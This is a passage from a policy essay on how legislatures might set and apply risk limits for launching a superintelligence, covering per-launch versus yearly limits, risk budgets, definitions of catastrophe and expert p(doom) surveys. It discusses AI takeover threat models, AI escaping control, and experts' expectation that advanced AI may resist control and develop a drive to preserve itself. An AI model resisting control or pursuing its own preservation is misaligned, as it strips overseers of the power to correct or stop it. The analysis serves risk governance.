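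Consensus is open to many of the same objections. Scientists who vote on whether a system is safe rely on the same unreliable evidence as those who calculate its risk. A company with a motive to understate its risk also has a motive to fund agreeable experts. Each scientist still makes value judgements, but privately. The best argument for consensus is that it avoids a false impression of precision. A calculated risk of 0.003% can look like a measurement when it is mostly guesswork, and officials may stop asking questions once they have it.

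Koessler and colleagues consider governments the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds. They note that the public can take part, as it did when the US nuclear regulator consulted Americans on its safety goals.

### A limit that a panel must agree has been met

The two approaches can work together. A legislature, or the parties to a treaty, could set the highest acceptable risk after public debate, and an independent panel could then judge whether a particular system was below it. The scientists would assess the system's risk but leave the decision about how much risk to take to the public. Kent wanted much the same for physics experiments, with the limit agreed well in advance.

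Suppose the limit is a one-off risk of 1 in 10,000, and nineteen members of a panel of twenty estimate the risk at 1 in 100,000, while the last estimates it at 10%. The average is then about 0.5%, or 50 times the limit, so if the panel uses the average, a single pessimist can block the launch. The median is 1 in 100,000, which is well within the limit, and it would stay there even if nine members chose 10%. A rule that eighteen of the twenty must estimate the risk below the limit falls between the two, because it would take three members to block the launch. The rule could matter as much as the limit, so the legislature should choose both at the same time.

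The panel should also weigh the arguments behind the estimates, not just count the estimates. A dissenter who thinks the risk is 10% should describe how the catastrophe would happen, and the others should answer in writing. If they cannot answer a good argument, it should outweigh their nineteen low estimates. If the dissenter has no specific argument but distrusts the whole enterprise, the panel's choice is harder, because many confident safety claims in the past deserved general distrust.

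A law could also keep the letter's second condition by putting the panel's finding to a public vote. Voters would then know the limit, the panel's estimates and the reasons for any dissent, which is far more than the people in these polls knew. The main danger is that no system ever passes, and that pressure builds to relax the limit instead of improving safety. Requiring another public vote to raise the limit would not remove that pressure, but those who wanted a higher limit would have to say so openly.

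## Risk per hour, per year and per decision

A legislature setting a legal limit would have to specify whether it applies per hour, per year or per decision. Aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour and nuclear regulators set them per year, whereas Aaronson's 2% is the risk from a single choice. Rates suit machines that run for years in large numbers, but humanity will launch its first superintelligence only once. To apply a rate to that launch, regulators would first have to decide how much time it represents.

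### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

The aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour applies separately to each kind of catastrophic system failure, meaning one that would normally destroy the plane. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, the FAA, traces this figure to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. Severe accidents then happened about once in a million flight-hours, and the British authority estimated that system faults caused a tenth of them. It reasoned that a new design should have less than one severe accident from system faults in 10 million hours.

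To check a plane against that total, engineers would have had to analyse all its systems together, which the authority found impractical. It assumed instead that a plane has at most 100 "failure conditions" that could bring it down, and gave each an equal share of the total:

10^-7 / 100 = 10^-9 per flight-hour

European regulators used the same derivation in the JAA's *System Design and Analysis* and wrote that they had assumed the number 100 "arbitrarily". The plane's systems together are therefore allowed a hundred times the one-in-a-billion risk.

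The world's commercial jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). At the limit, each failure condition would occur somewhere in the world about once every 13 years, and all 100 together would cause about eight catastrophes a year. Airlines have done much better, with 31 fatal accidents from all causes in the decade to 2025, or about three a year, by Boeing's count. One reason may be that the FAA doesn't rely on the number alone. It also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and it rejects a favourable calculation if experience shows that the failure can happen.

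The limit also leaves out some hazards. The FAA considers it infeasible to assign a probability to crew errors, and the JAA took the same view of software errors. Manufacturers control software errors by following rules for writing and checking code. A superintelligence would consist largely of software, so regulators might not assign it a failure rate even if they followed aviation practice exactly.

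### What the rate rests on

Commercial jets have flown almost two billion hours since 1959 and have had 2,219 recorded accidents, 645 of them fatal. Engineers can estimate how often a part fails because thousands of similar parts have been in service. When a plane crashes, investigators look for the cause and manufacturers fix it in the rest of the fleet. After two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed in 2018 and 2019, regulators grounded the model until Boeing had changed it.

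Early jets were far more dangerous than today's. The Flight Safety Foundation reports more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, now puts the rate at one per 5.6 million flights. That is almost 200 times lower than in 1959, although the two counts cover somewhat different aircraft. If the first fatal crash had ended aviation for good, aviation would have lasted fewer than 30,000 flights on average at the 1959 rate, or about eight hours of today's jet traffic.

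A first superintelligence would have no fleet and no accident record, and if it killed everyone, nobody could repair the design. The weaker models that millions of people use are something like a fleet, but experience with them is poor evidence about a superintelligence, as is a track record in alignment research. Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* that the practices that make jetliners reliable transfer to other technologies much less than people think.

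### Turning a yearly limit into a limit on one launch

If the risk is r in each year, the total risk over T years is

1 − (1 − r)^T

which is close to r × T while the total is small. The table applies this to Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year.

| Period over which the limit is spread | Total risk allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 100 million |
| 10 years | 1 in 10 million |
| 100 years | 1 in a million |
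| 10,000 years | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million years | 1% |

Under a limit of one in 100 million per year, a launch with a 1% risk of extinction would use up the risk allowed over a million years. Whether a launch exceeds the limit can depend on how many years its risk is averaged over, which the limit doesn't specify. At the 10% to 25% risk that heads of AI companies have estimated, a launch would exceed the limit whether the risk was averaged over one year or a century. But a launch with a one-in-a-million risk would exceed the limit if the risk was averaged over a year and meet it if averaged over a century.

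A developer would want to spread the risk over as many years as possible. A 1% risk spread over 10,000 years is one in a million per year, which British regulators call broadly acceptable for an individual. But the people alive at the launch would bear all of the risk. A century is easier to defend because it is about the longest any of them could expect to enjoy the benefits.

Aviation has a rule against this kind of dilution. Suppose a fault matters only at touchdown and has a one in 100 million chance of destroying the plane there. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, the risk would be one in a billion per hour, which is the limit. But the FAA divides the risk by one hour however long the flight lasts, so the fault exceeds the limit tenfold. By the same principle, a developer whose risk falls mainly at launch could not average it over the safer years that follow.

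Risk per hour can be as misleading as risk per century. A machine that ran continuously at the aviation limit of one in a billion per hour would have a 1 in 114,000 chance of catastrophe each year. That is nearly 900 times Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year, although the aviation limit sounds stricter. With 100 failure conditions, each at that limit, the yearly chance would be about 1 in 1,100. The International Federation of Airworthiness prefers to measure accidents by time of exposure, which it thinks "relates best to our lives". That works for dangers that grow with time, but it has no obvious application to one that arises at a single moment.

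*Big Bang, Low Bar* also takes its standard from aviation, using one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. It is hard to say what corresponds to a flight. If it is a launch, the limit is a one-time risk of one in 10 million. If it is a day of operation, the limit is about 1 in 27,000 per year. If it is a conversation, and people hold a billion of them a day, the limit is too loose to be useful, because it would allow for 100 extinctions a day.

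### When a one-off tolerance is used again

The opposite mistake is to apply a limit meant for one decision to every decision of the same kind, as in Häggström's example of accepting Aaronson's 2% for each new model. The probability of surviving n releases is then 0.98^n. The chance of a catastrophe is 18% after ten releases, passes 50% at 35 and reaches 87% at 100. Five developers who each released two models a year would reach 35 releases in three and a half years. To keep the total risk over those 35 releases at 2%, each release could carry a risk of at most about 1 in 1,700.

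This calculation assumes that the risk from each release is independent, which may be wrong. Suppose every developer uses the same control method, and the 2% is the chance that it fails on every superintelligence rather than on none. Then either the first release ends in catastrophe or no release does, and the total risk stays at 2% however many follow. The true total is probably between 2% and the calculated figure, because developers share methods but also make their own mistakes, and a method that controlled one system may not control a more capable successor.

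Total risk also depends on how many risky decisions are made. Koessler and colleagues think AI risk could come largely from a small number of important decisions, such as whether to start a large training run. If there are only three or four of these, the accumulation of risk is a minor problem, but nobody can count on there being so few while several companies are competing.

### A lifetime budget

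One remedy is for a legislature or treaty body to cap the combined probability of catastrophe from all superintelligence projects. The risk from each launch would count toward the cap, and once the cap was reached, nobody could launch anything that added to the risk.

Aviation again offers a partial precedent. The British authority set a total risk for the whole plane, then divided it among 100 failure conditions. The FAA also has a lifetime standard in words, which says that a catastrophic failure must not be expected during the entire operating life of all planes of a type. If 1,000 planes each fly 60,000 hours, a failure condition at the numerical limit has about a 6% chance of ever occurring, which is a reasonable meaning of "not expected" for a crash.

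Equal shares would require a guess at the number of launches, as arbitrary as aviation's figure of 100. Another method would allow each launch half of the remaining risk budget. With a budget of 2%, the first launch could carry a risk of 1%, the second 0.5% and the tenth about 1 in 50,000. The total would never exceed 2%, however many launches there were. But whoever launched first would get the largest share, which would reward haste at the most dangerous point. The body in charge could instead reserve most of the budget for the project with the greatest expected benefit, so that nobody used it on a slightly better product.

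Whoever kept count would have to know of every project in the world, including military ones, and have the power to refuse a launch. They would need an estimate of each system's risk before it ran, and if those estimates were ten times too low, a recorded total of 2% would mean a true total of nearly 20%. They would also have to judge how much two systems shared the same weaknesses, because counting a shared risk twice would use up the budget too soon.

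The hardest part might be keeping to the budget after a run of successes. A government that had survived ten launches could argue that only the next one matters, and it would be right that the risks it had survived don't make the next launch more dangerous. But if every government reasoned this way, each would start a new budget and the risks would accumulate as before. The budget works only if people commit to the total in advance and stick to it when the next launch looks attractive.

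### The launch and the years after it

Bostrom distinguishes step risks, which come from making a transition, from state risks, which people face for as long as they remain in some condition. Superintelligence could bring both. It might escape control soon after launch. Even if it did not, in some later year its goals might drift, somebody might misuse it, or it might help to create a weapon that nobody could defend against.

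If s is the risk of the launch and c the yearly risk afterwards, the probability of catastrophe within T years is

1 − (1 − s) × (1 − c)^T

A launch risk of 1% and a yearly risk of 0.01% contribute about equally to the total risk over the first century. Over 1,000 years, the yearly risk adds up to 9.5%, so a safety review that covered only the launch would miss most of the danger.

A one-off limit suits the launch, because there is no natural period over which to spread the risk. The thresholds from the timing models are one-off limits. A yearly limit suits the time afterwards and can be compared directly with the background hazard. If other dangers amounted to 0.1% a year and superintelligence reduced the total, including its own continuing risk, to 0.01%, the world would be safer in each year after a successful launch. Russell's limit also makes most sense as a yearly limit for this period,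 since he compares the risk to those from reactors and asteroids, which are ongoing.

A yearly limit is useful only if somebody can enforce it every year. A regulator can close a reactor that has become less safe. If people could still switch off a superintelligence, they could review its risk each year and withdraw permission if the risk rose. If they could not, whoever approved the launch would also be accepting the risk of every later year, so the one-off limit would have to cover the total. A yearly risk of 0.1% over a century would add almost ten percentage points to the risk of the launch.

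The transition to superintelligence may not happen on a single date. If the first superintelligence prevented anyone from building a dangerous rival, humanity would take the risk once. Otherwise, humanity would take it again with each new developer. A system might also become superintelligent through a series of updates, none of which looked important enough to count as a launch. To stop developers from avoiding the limit on risk through small updates, a regulator could count the risk against the limit whenever a developer did something irreversible, such as letting a system run on computers that nobody could shut down.

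## Which outcomes count as catastrophe

A legislature that capped the risk of launching a superintelligence at 1% would still have to define which outcomes count towards that 1%. People who publish risk estimates often don't define them. The campaign group PauseAI keeps a list of well-known people's "p(doom)", their probability that AI ends in disaster. It warns readers that the people listed define disaster differently and often give no date by which it would happen.

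Two estimates can also be nearly equal but describe different risks. Growiec and Prettner calculate p(doom) from four probabilities: that AI able to outperform people at all economic work arrives, that it takes over the important decisions, that its goals are wrong from the start, and that it cannot correct goals that were right at first. If each probability is 50%, p(doom) is 19%. If they are 100%, 30%, 30% and 50%, in that order, it is 20%. These inputs are illustrations, not forecasts. However, the 19% includes a 50% chance that nobody builds the AI. Anyone deciding whether to permit the AI needs to know the risk if somebody does build it, which is about 38% in the first case and still 20% in the second.

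### Extinction and life under AI rule

A law that limits the risk of extinction would have to state how soon extinction must follow the launch and what counts as death. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt counts an extinction only if everyone dies within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He also counts people as dead if an AI alters them so much without their consent that they become very different people. On those definitions, he guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of the people now alive on average, and would have a 25% chance of killing everyone. If he is right, a system with a 4% chance of taking over has a 1% chance of causing extinction, so it would meet a 2% limit on extinction risk but not a 2% limit on takeover risk.

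Greenblatt mainly argues that AIs rapidly expanding their industry across the planet would kill people as a side effect unless they had some reason not to, but that sparing people would probably take less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even a very slight wish to keep people alive might therefore be enough. He puts the chance of such a wish at about 85%. One reader put it at no more than 10% to 15%, arguing that if developers could make an AI care about people at all, it probably wouldn't have taken over. Levin objects in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that people would fight back instead of dying passively, and he expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. Greenblatt calls his notes speculative and low-effort, and a legislature could hardly rely on his 25%, but it would need some such figure to convert a limit on the risk of takeover into a limit on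 the risk of extinction.

Survival under AI rule might also be temporary. Growiec and Prettner treat delayed extinction as its own scenario. An AI might provide everything its makers thought to list but omit something people need, such as fresh water. People would then survive only until the AI found a way to produce the listed goods without fresh water. Harmful side effects of rapid growth could also build up while an AI with fixed goals did nothing about them. Or the AI might stop working after people came to depend on machines that only it could run. A risk limit that covered only the first ten years after a launch could miss all of these outcomes.

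People disagree even more about lasting AI rule that leaves everyone comfortable. In Growiec and Prettner's best scenario, an AI with good goals makes the important decisions indefinitely and humanity flourishes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity would lose an enormous part of its potential if it could no longer direct resources towards ends of its own choosing, even if nobody's quality of life fell. It classes permanent disempowerment, in which people can no longer command resources or influence events, as an existential catastrophe.

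Even someone who does not value human control for its own sake has reason to count losing it as a serious harm. Some writers on AI risk say they are largely comfortable with human disempowerment. They regard the preference for human control as arbitrary favouritism towards one species, and think that agents with different values can live in peace if they have reasons to compromise. Such a peace is plausible while AIs have something to gain from people. But once people had nothing left to offer, they would depend on the AIs' goodwill and could do nothing if it ended.

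Defining catastrophe as AI "takeover" would also leave unclear which outcomes count, because writers use the word differently. Growiec and Prettner include cases where people voluntarily hand over decisions to keep up with competitors. Greenblatt excludes cases where AIs gain power through deals with people that the AIs mostly honour.

### Losing control slowly, or to other people

Kulveit and colleagues are chiefly concerned that people could lose influence without any single disaster. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. Companies and governments therefore need people as workers, customers and taxpayers, and have to give them some of what they want. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, a company that insisted on human oversight would lose business to one that did not. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason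 to please its citizens. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence the politicians and public opinion that might otherwise have restrained them.

In the milder version, people stay rich and economic growth stays high, but people make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In the worse version, AIs outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios in which people slowly lose their influence, pointing out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A slow decline would leave time for voters to object or for progress to stall. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people would lose the means to object as they lost their economic power. This explains how the decline could become hard to reverse, but not how likely that is.

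Kulveit and colleagues think gradual improvements in AI could cause this decline without superintelligence, so much of the danger would remain under a ban. As a risk of lifting the ban, a legislature could fairly count only the amount by which superintelligence would make the decline more likely or harder to reverse.

People could also lose control to other people. Kulveit and colleagues note that even abhorrent regimes have relied on people, and have eventually collapsed if they failed to meet their basic needs. A ruler whose soldiers, police and workers were all AI would not depend on people in this way, so the tyranny could last indefinitely.

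Better control of AI would not prevent a permanent dictatorship, since the dictator would need an obedient AI. A limit that covered only AI escaping human control would reward developers for building a system that obeys its owner in everything, even though this could make tyranny more likely. Most people would lose much the same thing under a permanent dictator as under a permanent AI ruler, so there is a good case for treating the two alike.

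### A billion deaths, and suffering

The death of a billion people would be the worst event in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if humanity recovered. A law that limited only the risk of existential catastrophe would therefore not limit the risk of such an event.

How a billion deaths compare with extinction depends on whom one counts. If only people now alive count, a billion deaths are about an eighth as bad. For someone who thinks mainly of future generations, they would be a tiny fraction as bad if recovery were certain, but the disaster might also cause wars or destroy the institutions people needed to rebuild.

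Suffering on a vast scale could be worse than extinction. Greenblatt thinks it unlikely but possible that an AI would harm people as a threat against somebody who cared about them, and that this could be worse than death for the victims. Nobody knows whether AI systems can suffer. If they can, a company could run billions of copies of a system, and those copies might suffer while people prospered. That would not count as an existential catastrophe as usually defined, because humanity's prospects would be intact, so anyone who thinks it should count would have to list it separately.

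### Gross and net risk

In the preamble to *AGI Ruin*, a June 2022 essay listing reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was explaining that he did not demand perfect safety. His bar was far lower: "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". He thought developers were not on course to meet even this standard.

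He was also talking about an AI that would carry out a "pivotal" task to stop anyone else from building a deadly one. His example, which he did not advocate, was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Without such a task, he expected several developers to become able to destroy the world within about two years of the first. Even odds of catastrophe are better than near-certain death, but death would no longer be nearly certain under a prohibition that worked, so his figure can't be used to decide when to lift one.

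Gross risk counts the catastrophes a launch would cause. Net risk subtracts those it would prevent, which requires an assumption about what would happen without the launch. For example, a hypothetical launch might carry a 2% risk of existential catastrophe but, if it succeeds, end all other existential dangers, which otherwise amount to 0.1% a year.

| What would happen without the launch | Risk in that case | Net risk of the launch |
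|---|---|---|
| Nothing subtracted (gross risk) | – | 2% |
| A perfectly safe launch ten years later | 1% | 1 percentage point |
| A permanent ban, judged over a century | 9.5% | −7.5 points |
| A rival's launch with a 10% risk | 10% | −8 points |

The system is the same in every row. Under a temporary prohibition, it is usually fairer to compare it with a later, safer launch than with a permanent ban or a reckless rival, as a developer who wanted permission would naturally do.

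The choice of baseline is easy to overlook because "marginal risk" sounds like a property of the system. Companies measure it against different baselines, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let the total risk grow exponentially. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's rules let it justify a deployment by the added risk relative to competitors.

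Koessler and colleagues add that regulators should state any increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in fatal heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks.

Older industries sometimes offset one risk against another. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", which lets an operator accept a new risk after achieving an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. Kent refused to let the risk from asteroids excuse the risk from a collider, but the collider would not have stopped any asteroids. His objection has much less force if superintelligence would remove the danger being subtracted from its own risk.

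A better reason for caution is that the same benefit could be counted twice. Binder's launch threshold already rises with the danger of waiting. A developer could argue for a high limit because superintelligence would prevent pandemics, and then subtract the prevented pandemics from its own risk. It is safer to count those benefits only when choosing the limit, and then compare the gross risk with that limit.

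### Misuse and war

Gross risk should include misuse. Growiec and Prettner leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, and acknowledge that the total danger is therefore greater than they assume. If a terrorist group used a superintelligence to design a plague, the harm to the victims would be the same even though the system had worked as intended. Some risk of an engineered plague exists without superintelligence, so only the increase should count against the launch.

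A war provoked by the project is harder to classify. It might start before the launch, while a safety panel was still examining the system, and the panel's examination would not reveal the danger. The risk comes from the decision to let the project go ahead, so whoever makes that decision should count it. But this would give rivals a kind of veto, since a hostile government could push any foreign project over the limit by threatening to attack it. Ignoring the threat would be worse, because deaths in the war would matter as much as deaths caused by the system. An agreement among the rivals to lift the ban together would remove much of the danger of war, and with it the veto.

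A war provoked by the ban itself belongs with the other dangers of waiting, which a legislature would consider when it chose the limit.

### A weighted budget

Regulators could combine these outcomes by multiplying the probability of each by a weight for how bad it is compared with extinction, then capping the sum. This would limit expected harm, which is how *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed framework for monitoring AI, defines risk.

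Suppose the cap is 1%, and a system has a 0.2% chance of causing extinction, a 1% chance of permanently disempowering humanity and a 2% chance of killing a billion people. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the total is

(0.2% × 1) + (1% × 0.5) + (2% × 0.1) = 0.9%

and the system passes. If disempowerment is as bad as extinction, its weight rises to 1, the total becomes 1.4%, and the same system fails. The verdict changes when that weight passes 0.6. In either case, the chance that one of the three disasters happens is 3.2%, so a "1% budget" can permit far more than a 1% chance of something terrible.

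The table applies four sets of weights to this system. The third counts only deaths among people now alive, and uses Greenblatt's guess that a takeover without extinction would kill about 35% of them. The fourth gives almost all the weight to humanity's long-term prospects.

| Basis of the weights | Extinction | Disempowerment | A billion deaths | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment half as bad as extinction | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9% | Pass |
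| Disempowerment as bad as extinction | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.4% | Fail |
| Deaths among people now alive | 1 | 0.35 | 0.125 | 0.8% | Pass |
| Humanity's long-term prospects | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 1.2% | Fail |

A weight can also exceed 1. If vast suffering were ten times as bad as extinction, a 0.02% chance of it would raise the total from 0.9% to 1.1% and reverse the decision. The categories must not overlap. A takeover that killed a billion people and disempowered the rest would have to go in one category, with a weight that covered both harms, or regulators would count it twice.

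Technical knowledge cannot settle whether disempowerment deserves a weight of 0.5 or 1, so the scientists who estimate the probabilities have no special claim to set the weights. Developers have an obvious reason to favour low weights for the outcomes their systems are most likely to cause. A legislature or treaty body would be a better choice, provided it fixed the weights before anyone submitted a system for approval. If it waited, a small change from 0.65 to 0.55 could turn a failure into a pass. The panel could also report the range of weights within which a system passes, because legislators who could not agree on an exact weight for disempowerment might still agree that it was above 0.6.

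Worse, weights let a developer use up the whole risk limit on one outcome. With a weight of 0.1, a system with a 10% chance of killing a billion people and no other dangers would just meet a 1% limit. Few legislatures would knowingly permit that. Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem whether a single unacceptable risk should make a whole system unacceptable. They also find that AI companies mostly judge risks one by one and don't state the total.

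Separate limits for each outcome would prevent this. Legislators would also not have to say how many deaths are as bad as a permanent dictatorship, although setting a stricter limit for one than for the other would involve a similar judgement. But separate limits can rule out a design that is safer overall. Suppose the limits were exactly the probabilities in the example, and engineers could cut the risk of extinction from 0.2% to 0.05% by accepting a rise in the risk of disempowerment from 1% to 1.1%. The original weighted total would fall from 0.9% to 0.8%, but the new design would exceed the limit on disempowerment.

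A law could use both methods, capping the weighted total at 1% and setting a looser ceiling on each outcome. If the ceilings were 0.3% for extinction, 1.5% for disempowerment and 3% for a billion deaths, the engineers could make their improvement, and the system with a 10% chance of killing a billion people would fail.

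## Whether so small a risk could be shown

A ceiling of 0.3% on the risk of extinction is useful only if a safety panel can tell, before launch, whether a system's risk is 0.2% or 0.4%. Russell's limit would be far harder to apply, because the panel would have to tell a risk of one in 100 million from one in a million.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why very small estimates deserve suspicion even when careful people produce them. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound, but the argument may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. The probability that matters is

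P = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose one argument in 1,000 of this quality has a serious flaw, and the system carries a 1% risk if this argument is flawed. The case where the argument is sound adds about one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times larger. If the report had claimed one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in 100,000. The developer could lower it only by making the argument more reliable, or by showing that the system would be fairly safe even if the argument failed.

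One flaw in 1,000 may be too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. A long argument is more likely to contain an error. One analysis of the Brookhaven collider used about 30 steps to calculate a risk of less than 2 in a billion per year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%, more than a million times the yearly risk the physicists calculated.

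Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the collider's safety case after the machine had been running for five years. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would have been left to observe it. The corrected limit on the risk was even lower, so this flaw was harmless. Many flaws in such arguments are harmless, which is why the formula needs a separate figure for the risk if the argument fails.

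Mistakes in arithmetic are easier to catch than mistakes in the model or theory behind it. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. When Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, nobody knew that radioactivity heats the planet from inside, so rechecking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error. Calculations of the risk from superintelligence may have the same problem, since nobody has tested the theories behind them on anything smarter than a person.

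When a report gives a middling probability, a hidden error could just as easily mean that the danger is smaller than claimed as that it is larger. But an estimate of one in a billion can fall only slightly and can rise a great deal, so allowing for error raises it. The same reasoning lowers estimates at the other extreme. Someone who has an argument for a 99% chance of catastrophe, but thinks the argument has a 10% chance of being wrong and would otherwise put the risk at 10%, should estimate the risk at about 90%.

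Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They say there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so holding on to it seems just as dangerous and the two risks cancel out. This argument would not help a developer of superintelligence, because researchers have described several plausible ways superintelligence could cause a catastrophe.

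### The shuttle's two failure rates

Estimates also go wrong because the people who make them want a particular answer. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price recalls the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers told the commission of inquiry that they had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, who put the risk at about 1 in 100. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 270 years and expected to lose one. Two of the 135 shuttle flights killed their crews, a rate of about 1 in 68, which is slightly higher than the engineers' estimate.

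The managers' figure was a target, and people can easily mistake a target for an estimate. A legal limit already gives developers a motive to report a low risk, and this confusion adds to it.

The day before Challenger's launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the shuttle's booster seals, argued for hours that the cold made it too dangerous to fly. Their managers at first agreed and recommended a delay, but overruled them after NASA officials objected. The engineers had designed the seals and had warned about them six months earlier. Nobody will understand a superintelligence that well before its first launch, and a company that has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it will be at least as impatient as NASA was.

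### Asking AI researchers for a number

The risk if the safety argument fails is the hardest term in the formula to estimate. With a particle collider, it is reasonable to hope that nothing would happen even if the safety report were wrong. For superintelligence, the closest thing to an estimate is the risk that researchers expect without having yet seen a convincing safety argument.

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. Some of them estimated how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers. The mean is much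 higher because a minority gave very large figures.

AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median estimate had doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only slightly, to 18.3%. Across 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

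People often misquote these figures. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher, one of the researchers behind the MIRI treaty, described the median view as a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". The survey question also covered disempowerment, which could leave everyone alive. It set no date, and it did not ask respondents to assume that anyone builds superintelligence. Researchers who doubt that superintelligence will be built might give a higher figure if they had to assume it.

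Other surveys define the outcome far more loosely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. But a loss of $100 billion, which a bad hurricane can cause, could count as catastrophic.

Forecasters disagree even more widely than these averages suggest. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle 90% of estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%, even after leaving out seven people who answered zero. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton says of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", but he also says 10% seems a reasonable estimate.

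### Why they disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who work on or study AI and found two clusters of belief. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that developers can switch off any that misbehave. People in the second see advanced AI as an agent that may resist control, and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Safety researchers tended to disagree that people overstate catastrophic risks, averaging 1.6 on a five-point scale of agreement, while industry staff averaged 3.6.

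The least worried respondents also knew the least about safety research. Almost two-thirds of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the term. It refers to the idea, which Häggström relies on, that almost any goal gives an AI reason to preserve itself. Field takes the link between low worry and low knowledge as a sign that safety researchers need to explain their ideas better. It could equally be that people who already worry about AI read about the danger. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, so the survey can't show which explanation is right.

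If experts disagree about what kind of thing a superintelligence would be, better measurements of present systems may not bring their estimates together. Talking to people does change their answers. Kestin and Soares polled 89 people before and after an event at Harvard where Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could kill everyone and then took questions for most of an hour. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, though nobody had learned anything new about a particular system. The audience had chosen to attend, so the poll is weak evidence of what most people think, but it shows how easily such estimates change.

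Some researchers think the surveys invite high answers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American association, says he declined to take part in the 2023 survey because many of its questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions on extinction did not specify how it would happen. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers that at least one survey should ask whether researchers consider existential risk a concern.

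When researchers at University College London asked people in the field an open-ended question about what worried them most about AI, only about 3% of 3,718 answers named existential risk (Karanam, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). This is compatible with AI Impacts' findings, because someone can put the risk of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation. But it suggests that many of AI Impacts' respondents had not thought much about the probability before being asked for one.

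The wording of a question affects survey answers even where nobody suspects alarmism. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When they were asked about automating every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2098.

Only about one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and those who were worried may have been more likely to reply. But staff at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, and some of them give higher figures. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and that Geoffrey Irving, who used to work there, puts it at about 50%. Both were interviewed for a series whose makers acknowledge that they did not choose a representative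 group.

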